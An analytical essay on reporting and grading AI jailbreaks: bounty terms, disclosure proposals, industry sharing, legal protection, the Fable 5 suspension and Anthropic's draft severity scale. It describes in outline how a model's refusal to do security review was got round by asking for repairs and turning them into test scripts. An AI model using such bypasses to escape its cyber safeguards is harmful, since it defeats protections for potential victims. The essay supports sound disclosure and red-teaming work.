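SpaceXAI takes reports about its models by e-mail. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak this way, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He writes that he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have fixed the problem without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing can't know when publication would be safe. In FAR.AI's test the following July, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak, which gives little reason to think the company had fixed such problems thoroughly.

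A finder can also report a jailbreak to an independent buyer. Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme, started in 2024, pays for flaws, including jailbreaks, in language models from various companies. Such a buyer has less reason than the developer to play down a flaw, but it still depends on the developer to fix it.

### The case against the current terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many companies have no official route for reporting jailbreaks, and that even where one exists, it may not reach the people who can act. They have often had to contact employees they knew personally, which most researchers can't do. They also say that a person who isn't accepted into a bounty programme, or won't sign an agreement, has "nowhere" to disclose a dangerous jailbreak safely. That is too strong, because Anthropic has an e-mail address for such reports.

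They object most to the non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss jailbreaks, even fixed ones, the test questions, the classifiers or the other participants. Under OpenAI's April terms, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participants need the company's express consent to disclose anything. In computer security, by contrast, someone who finds a flaw usually waits a few months and then publishes it.

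The agreements also seem to stop finders from warning other companies. If someone in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, then on a plain reading of Anthropic's terms, they would need Anthropic's consent to report it to OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement could likewise require its consent before they report it to Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this situation legally ambiguous. A careful finder might therefore tell only one company, or neither.

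Developers can share a jailbreak report even when the person who found the jailbreak can't. Anthropic's terms let it store, share and publish participants' submissions indefinitely for safety research and related purposes, so it could pass a jailbreak to a competitor the day it receives it. The terms allow a coordinated response, but they leave the decision to Anthropic, which may not want its rivals to know about the weakness.

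The third complaint is that each developer decides how serious a report is, often using a rubric that outsiders can't read. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to call a jailbreak minor or less than universal. Gleave writes that developers dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are. Experts can disagree in good faith about whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when a developer is disputing a finding out of self-interest.

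Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices. In summer 2026 its panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Those grades cover much more than jailbreak reports, so they are little help in judging any one reporting route.

A company might also ignore reports because it fears lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. The two also report that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away after public criticism. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it isn't evidence that any company ignored a report for that reason. Silence may not protect a company, because the finder still has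 a copy of the e-mailed report.

Bad terms can make publication more likely. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an agreement for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it. Users of the discussion site Hacker News made similar objections to OpenAI's biology bounty, and one said the subject interested them but the agreement was a lot to ask. Nobody knows how many capable people these agreements deter. If those people are also the most inclined to publish, the agreements could keep some findings secret while causing others to be published.

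### Why developers want secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed could help someone cause serious harm. Even after one company fixes it, the answers it produced can still be dangerous, and the prompt may still work on a competitor's model or on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Fixes are usually partial, so secrecy can remain useful for the company's own model too. Anthropic also has a practical reason to hide its test questions, because people who knew them in advance could prepare answers that scored well without finding a general weakness. Details of the classifiers could also help attackers.

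These are reasons to keep prompts, answers and test questions private, but they don't explain why a participant can't say that a jailbreak existed, how often it worked or how long the company took to fix it. In its published terms, Anthropic says only that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality. It allows disclosure with permission but doesn't say when it will consent. The restriction would matter less if the company usually agreed.

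When Anthropic discovers a flaw in someone else's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, unless it sees a compelling security reason to wait. But it gives no comparable date to people who report biological jailbreaks to it. The same deadlines might be reckless for publishing a full biological prompt, but they would be reasonable for a short statement that omitted the prompt and the answers.

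Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can accept jailbreaks without such a strict agreement. Finders can publish after coordinating the timing and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic needed to show the government that it had a credible process. That is plausible, but the subject probably matters too. When announcing the programme, Anthropic noted that security professionals have long regarded finding and responsibly disclosing software flaws as beneficial on balance. Biologists have no comparable tradition of publishing ways to get weapon instructions, so a company could reasonably be more cautious about biology jailbreaks.

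### A standard report and a central office

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow the agreements first. An agreement would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also tell governments and any other company whose models have the same weakness. This would remove most of the objection with little loss of safety, as long as the general description didn't reveal a technique simple enough to copy.

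They also want each developer to accept reports all year on a wide range of harms, and to publish a rubric that an outside expert could apply. An independent expert would hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, a senior leader would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published totals. A company that often marked reports down would then damage its reputation.

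One longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent body that would check who is submitting a report, grade it with help from specialists and notify every affected company at the same time under a limited embargo. Finders would receive credit and a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long fixes took. Those figures would help settle the dispute over how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks.

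The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for several of the most capable models, so a thief would need to break into only one place to steal them. It would also depend on money from the companies it graded. Gleave is not a neutral observer, because FAR.AI does the sort of testing that a clearinghouse might need to commission. These problems don't make the proposal wrong, but the clearinghouse would need strong security and funding that a displeased developer couldn't withdraw.

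The proposal builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors. In their summary, Longpre and Appel distinguish between tests run by a company itself, by contractors it pays, and by researchers with no contract. The researchers with no contract are the most independent but have the least protection. Many of them don't report what they find, partly because they don't know what to report, when, or to whom.

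Longpre and Appel recommend a standard flaw report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy that the behaviour violates, and includes tags to help the developer set priorities. A separate interface would let finders report anonymously and still answer the developer's questions. An ordinary e-mail address, such as those at Anthropic and SpaceXAI, does neither well. Their proposed central body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would also send reports to the companies that host models or build products on them.

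Their scope is much wider than Barton-Cooper and Gleave's, covering bad mental-health advice and sexual images made without consent as well as jailbreaks. A finder would not need to decide whether a problem was a security issue before reporting it. But a centre that accepted every kind of bad answer could receive far more reports than it could check, and a report of a biological jailbreak might wait behind the others unless the tags worked well.

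FLARE-AI is the part of this plan that people can already use. Researchers from six universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, released the open-source tool in July 2026. It can send reports to CERT/CC, which already handles jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave caution that the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. It solves much of the problem of where to send a report, but it can't make a company fix anything, and it doesn't provide the bounty or the agreed severity rubric that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

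Independent testers have begun to write their own disclosure rules. Transluce, a research organisation, reports security vulnerabilities to developers before publishing them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes these from behavioural flaws, which include most weaknesses in safeguards, and counts universal jailbreaks and the most severe cyber and biological ones as security vulnerabilities. This distinction sensibly avoids an embargo on every minor jailbreak. But the policy's definition of a security vulnerability also requires a specific and feasible technical fix. Someone who thought a jailbreak had no such fix could conclude that it fell outside the category, even if publishing it would be especially dangerous.

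### Sharing between developers

A developer that receives a jailbreak can warn its competitors directly. Anthropic argued in an early statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that developers needed a process for telling one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, now provides such a process.

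Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as particular attackers), and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) names Anthropic, Google and Meta among the signatories. Google and Meta can therefore receive jailbreaks from competitors, even though, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, their own disclosure programmes don't accept them from outsiders.

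The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have exchanged "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, with legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks, the companies that supplied them or any fixes that resulted. Its description could fit a single exchange of old prompts or a weekly exchange of new ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much members use the sharing arrangement, which the Forum could publish without revealing any prompts.

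Companies have reasons not to share new jailbreaks with competitors. Sharing one admits a weakness and gives competitors material for training their classifiers, and a company can benefit from what others share without contributing. But if attackers can move to whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak, as FAR.AI's results suggest, helping a competitor also reduces a danger that no company can remove alone. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members, starting with other leading developers.

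Private sharing doesn't inform the public or the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes and that one mechanism shouldn't be used for all three. The Forum is right that engineers need details that a public notice should omit. But its argument also means that its exchange can't replace the independent record that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

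The Forum may help more with grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's draft scale for comparing jailbreaks across companies, which is open for comment until 21 December. The draft focuses on cyber attacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. A common scale would make differences between companies easier to see, but each developer could still grade its own product generously.

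### Legal protection for finders

A person can get into trouble just for finding a jailbreak, even before deciding what to do with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model violates developers' usage policies. Longpre and Appel add that a company could read its bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection broadly enough to cover ordinary research. The most likely penalty is probably a closed account, but a researcher who can't rule out a lawsuit may decide not to do the research.

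Safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules, is meant to remove that fear. Longpre and Appel propose that companies publish rules of engagement and take no legal action without evidence that the researcher broke them. The company would then have to point to a violation, whereas many researchers now have to hope that it will accept their good intentions.

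Anthropic makes a narrower promise in its security policy. It won't take legal action over research and disclosure that follow the policy, but it decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and the promise doesn't mention account closures. The policy also excludes jailbreaks from the security bounty and doesn't specify whether the promise covers people who report them by e-mail. Researchers can ask Anthropic whether they're covered before they start testing.

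The detailed conditions also suit software flaws better than jailbreaks. Researchers must not disrupt the service, for instance by using tools that generate a lot of traffic. That could be a problem for anyone running automated searches through hundreds of thousands of prompts. Researchers must also wait for written confirmation before disclosing a flaw to anyone else, and their reports must be unconditional. It isn't clear whether a researcher who announces a fixed publication deadline, as Google's Project Zero does, would keep the policy's protection. But under the policy, researchers are always free to report similar flaws in other companies' products.

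A company can waive only its own claims. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the government considers exemptions every three years. Researchers asked for one that would cover studies of bias and other flaws in generative AI. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, following the Copyright Office's recommendation, denied it. The Office was not persuaded that section 1201 was causing the problems the researchers described, such as the risk of losing their accounts. The decision gave jailbreak researchers no new protection and left companies free to enforce their terms of use, but it didn't make writing a jailbreak prompt illegal.

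The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives some testers more protection. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators access to their riskiest models and not to retaliate against them for testing and publishing, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, including following the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. An evaluator who found a jailbreak during such testing could probably rely on this commitment. It is less likely to help someone who found one on an ordinary account, because the code is voluntary and the commitment concerns evaluators the company has given access.

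## The Fable 5 suspension and the scoring of jailbreak severity

Developers usually decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is. In June 2026, one report about Claude Fable 5 also reached the US government, which made its own assessment within about a day, and Anthropic had to take its two newest models offline. The argument that followed was largely about severity. There was no agreed way to measure it, and Anthropic has since drafted a scale.

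### Who found the jailbreak and who heard about it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models to defend software. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had much stronger safeguards. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that internal and external red-teamers had tested Fable 5 for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic's documentation for the model also reported a jailbreak by AISI. AISI developed it within hours for single exchanges, and within days extended it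 to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 just after its release and found a request that bypassed some of the model's cyber safeguards. Amazon was an unusual finder because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of Glasswing's first partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure requires. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models.

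Other reports suggest the approach was more deliberate. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening and the next morning. Fortune (2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was answering a request rather than bypassing Anthropic.

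On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic. The Decoder reports instead that the 90-minute deadline came with the formal order, which the government sent at 5:20 p.m. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump had approved the decision.

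The order imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without government approval. The restriction also applied to many of Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Few people had seen Amazon's report by then. Anthropic sent a copy to the bug-bounty specialist Katie Moussouris, who wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic can't have had long to respond, since the order came only three days after the release. Telling the government ended the chance of a quiet fix almost as abruptly as publishing would have, although the technique stayed private for the time being. Herrera and Nolan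 say it is unclear whether Jassy expected this.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

The administration's account comes mainly from a 13 June post by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks considered such a bypass clearly serious and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

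Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. Anthropic did keep Fable 5 online until the order came, but the claim that it refused a fix is harder to support. Anthropic estimates that adjusting a classifier takes one to ten days, and this repair took up to 18. On 12 June the company could have withdrawn the model or left it up while working on a repair, but it couldn't have produced a tested fix that afternoon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

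Anthropic replied that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could release almost no new models. That follows if the standard covers every jailbreak, since skilled people can jailbreak every current model in some way. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. The Commerce Department issued the order, and in the same month a scientist at NIST, one of its agencies, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. But an administration official told Axios that the government was concerned only about models at the level of Mythos or above. Under that narrower standard, the question is whether the jailbreak gave anyone Mythos's abilities.

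The jailbreak may also have been only part of the reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had upset officials by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. Semafor's source mentioned suspected access by a China-linked group, which Anthropic says the White House never raised when they discussed the jailbreak. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner cited the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether objective security concerns were behind the decision. Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but it is a good reason not to treat the order as a measure of the jailbreak's severity.

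The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

### What the technique unlocked

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Moussouris, gives the fullest public description of Amazon's experiment. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

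Moussouris considers this everyday defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, agrees because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. Their signatures therefore support the general claim that other models already find software flaws, but aren't evidence of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5.

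Kahn points out a difficulty with her view. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could make the same request to learn where the flaws are. Anthropic also describes the results as less benign than Moussouris does, saying that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe the same output, because a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw. The same code could fall into more than one category under Anthropic's published rules, which treat repairing known flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse.

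Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration reproduced it. The company names the models but gives no success rates.

This is good evidence that Amazon's report contained nothing weaker models could not have produced. It is weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the technique, because known and planted flaws may have been too easy to reveal a difference between Fable 5 and the weaker models. A better test would make the same request about flaws that only Mythos-level models can find. If Fable 5 found them, Sacks would have been right about the danger, even though Amazon's examples were routine.

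### The repair and the return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but the first talks had ended by 16 June with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, which it does over 99% of the time. False positives also rose, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users get a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

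Outsiders have checked some of this. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't claim this. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its opinion does little to justify the suspension.

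Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. Her first claim was too strong, because the classifier did stop the reported technique. The additional false positives are the damage she had in mind. After Fable 5 returned, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Resilient Cyber describes a false positive that occurred during a search for research on jailbreaks, when a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.

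The technique was public by 15 June, when Moussouris described it and news sites repeated her description. The repaired model came back about two weeks later. The early publication probably did little harm, since customers couldn't use Fable 5 at the time and weaker models would apparently do the same work. Taking the model offline protected against early publication better than any embargo could, but every customer lost access to it.

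### How the draft scale works

Anthropic blamed some of the trouble on the lack of a common scale for jailbreak severity. Without one, there is no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks are urgent or for governments to decide when to act. Politico reported that the deal the two sides were negotiating in mid-June also included a shared way of judging jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, including the company that found the jailbreak.

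After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (G) | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences (a score of 4) |
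| Breadth (B) | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many distinct tasks |
| Ease of weaponization (W) | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability (D) | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

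Capability gain comes first. If G is zero, the reviewers stop and record CJS-0. Otherwise they add the scores,

S = G + B + W + D,

and the total determines the provisional level. They can raise this level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include an output that is dangerous by itself, such as a critical flaw in widely used software that other people would struggle to find. Reviewers can also raise the level if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another unfixed one, or if no fix is likely soon.

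Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by a similar amount. A jailbreak with a total of S is then k^S times as dangerous as one with no points, where k is the effect of one point. But very different jailbreaks can have the same total. One could give experts a severe new capability, scoring 4, but score zero on the other axes because it works on a single flaw, takes great skill to use and remains confidential. Another could score one point on every axis and also total 4, although many people would worry more about the first. Reviewers could raise the first one's rating because of its output, but they couldn't lower the second one's if they thought the sum exaggerated its danger.

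*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of Anthropic's scale. One is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. It gets full marks for discoverability because it is public, and high marks for breadth because it works on so many tasks. It is also easy to use, since anyone can paste it. If it also gives attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, the total reaches the critical band. Anthropic rates it CJS-4. The other is an SQL injection example like those in common tutorials. An attacker gains nothing from it, so the scoring stops at the first axis with CJS-0, however public or easy to use the prompt is.

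Anthropic's Log4Shell examples show how a jailbreak's severity rating can fall as other tools improve, even if the model does the same thing. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library, became public in December 2021. In the first example, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The capability gain would have been large and the rating high. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so using a jailbroken model to find it provides no capability gain and the rating is CJS-0.

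Most of the disagreement over the Amazon report concerns one axis of the scale, capability gain. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. If Sacks is right that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's cyber abilities, the capability gain could be as high as 4. The jailbreak would then lose some points on ease because it required manual steps, but score high on discoverability because the request was so simple. If the two sides had had the scale in June, they would have known what to test, but they would still have needed a tester they both trusted.

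### What it means for publishing

A finder can change a jailbreak's severity score by choosing whether to publish it. Discoverability can score zero if a trusted finder keeps the technique confidential, but posting it raises discoverability to the maximum and increases the total, even though the model and the prompt haven't changed. Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity, and to start deploying preliminary protections against the worst jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how serious they are. The higher score is justified because public jailbreaks are more dangerous. But a finder whose private report has gone unanswered could make the jailbreak more urgent by posting it, which coordinated disclosure is meant to discourage. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by promising a quick reply to every private report, whatever its severity.

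Scoring a confidential technique at zero also assumes that nobody else will find it soon. CNAS notes that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had reportedly jailbroken Fable 5 within days. If any of them had used the same request, Amazon's silence would have protected very little. The draft partly allows for this, because an easily found technique can score as if it were public, and Mitchell mentions a step for techniques that standard red-teaming would turn up. Reviewers would still have to estimate the chance of rediscovery, which software researchers have found difficult even with records of thousands of flaws.

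On the CJS scale, a jailbreak can score as more severe if no near-term fix exists, which is a reason to keep it private for longer. This works against publication deadlines, which normally apply whether or not a patch exists. A developer that wanted to prevent publication could cite its own slow progress as evidence of severity. The rule also fits poorly with Google's policy of excluding jailbreaks from its bounty because they take so long to fix. If slow repairs make jailbreaks more dangerous, Google has more reason to want reports of them.

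The Log4Shell example suggests that a finder could instead wait to publish until widely available tools can do everything the jailbreak unlocks. Publishing would then give attackers nothing new, even if the developer never fixed the jailbreak. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, so the wait might not be long. But the jailbreak would have become less severe only because dangerous abilities had spread. It is also unclear which tools should count as widely available. If attackers can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58, its abilities are arguably available to anyone, and xAI's weak safeguards would lower the official severity of jailbreaks of other companies' models.

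As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards. If someone privately reports such a jailbreak to the company, the government may now learn of it too.

### Critics and rival scales

Resilient Cyber welcomes a common scale but thinks Anthropic may repeat the mistakes of CVSS, whose scores don't show which software flaws attackers are likely to use. According to Resilient Cyber, ranking flaws by the predicted likelihood of attack can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work. CJS comes closer than CVSS to measuring likelihood because it includes how easily attackers can obtain and use a jailbreak, but none of its four axes covers whether anyone is using it.

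Resilient Cyber's stronger complaint is that the CJS draft gives a jailbreak the same score wherever the model is deployed. The same jailbreak may draw an embarrassing answer from a customer-service chatbot, or shut down a company's servers if used on an agent that controls them. Businesses could adjust the score for their own systems, as they were supposed to do with CVSS, but Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

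Critics also object to AI developers running the scale, which Resilient Cyber compares to software makers maintaining a scale for their own flaws. The Fable 5 case illustrates the concern, because Anthropic relied heavily on its own tests to conclude that the jailbreak was minor. The rule against lowering a score offers some protection against a developer that wants to play down a jailbreak, but only after someone has scored the axes. A lenient judgement that the capability gain is zero ends the process before the rule applies.

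Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent home for the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP already has a broader scoring system for AI flaws, called AIVSS, at version 0.8. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project, in which Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also represented. The proposal would spread control among more organisations but wouldn't exclude companies with a stake in the scores.

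CNAS proposes that the government grade jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models and judge the severity before anyone chose a response. They would also authorise public disclosure. Three of CNAS's four axes, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match CJS's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak lasts through a long conversation or an agent's extended task, which CJS doesn't measure separately.

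Reproducing a jailbreak before acting on it would improve on what happened in June. But a government can be an interested party too, as Warner's doubts about the Fable 5 order show, and an official veto over publication could conflict with free-speech law. By mid-July the White House had launched a clearinghouse, according to Moussouris, but it coordinates finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

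Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme scores jailbreaks on another scale, from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how many models and companies a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. A technique that works on five companies' chatbots can score higher than one that works on a single chatbot. CJS counts tasks and targets but not the companies affected, which is an odd omission for a scale meant for the whole industry.

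Developers haven't settled on any of these scales. Anthropic still describes CJS as an early draft, and the Frontier Model Forum's scale is a draft too.
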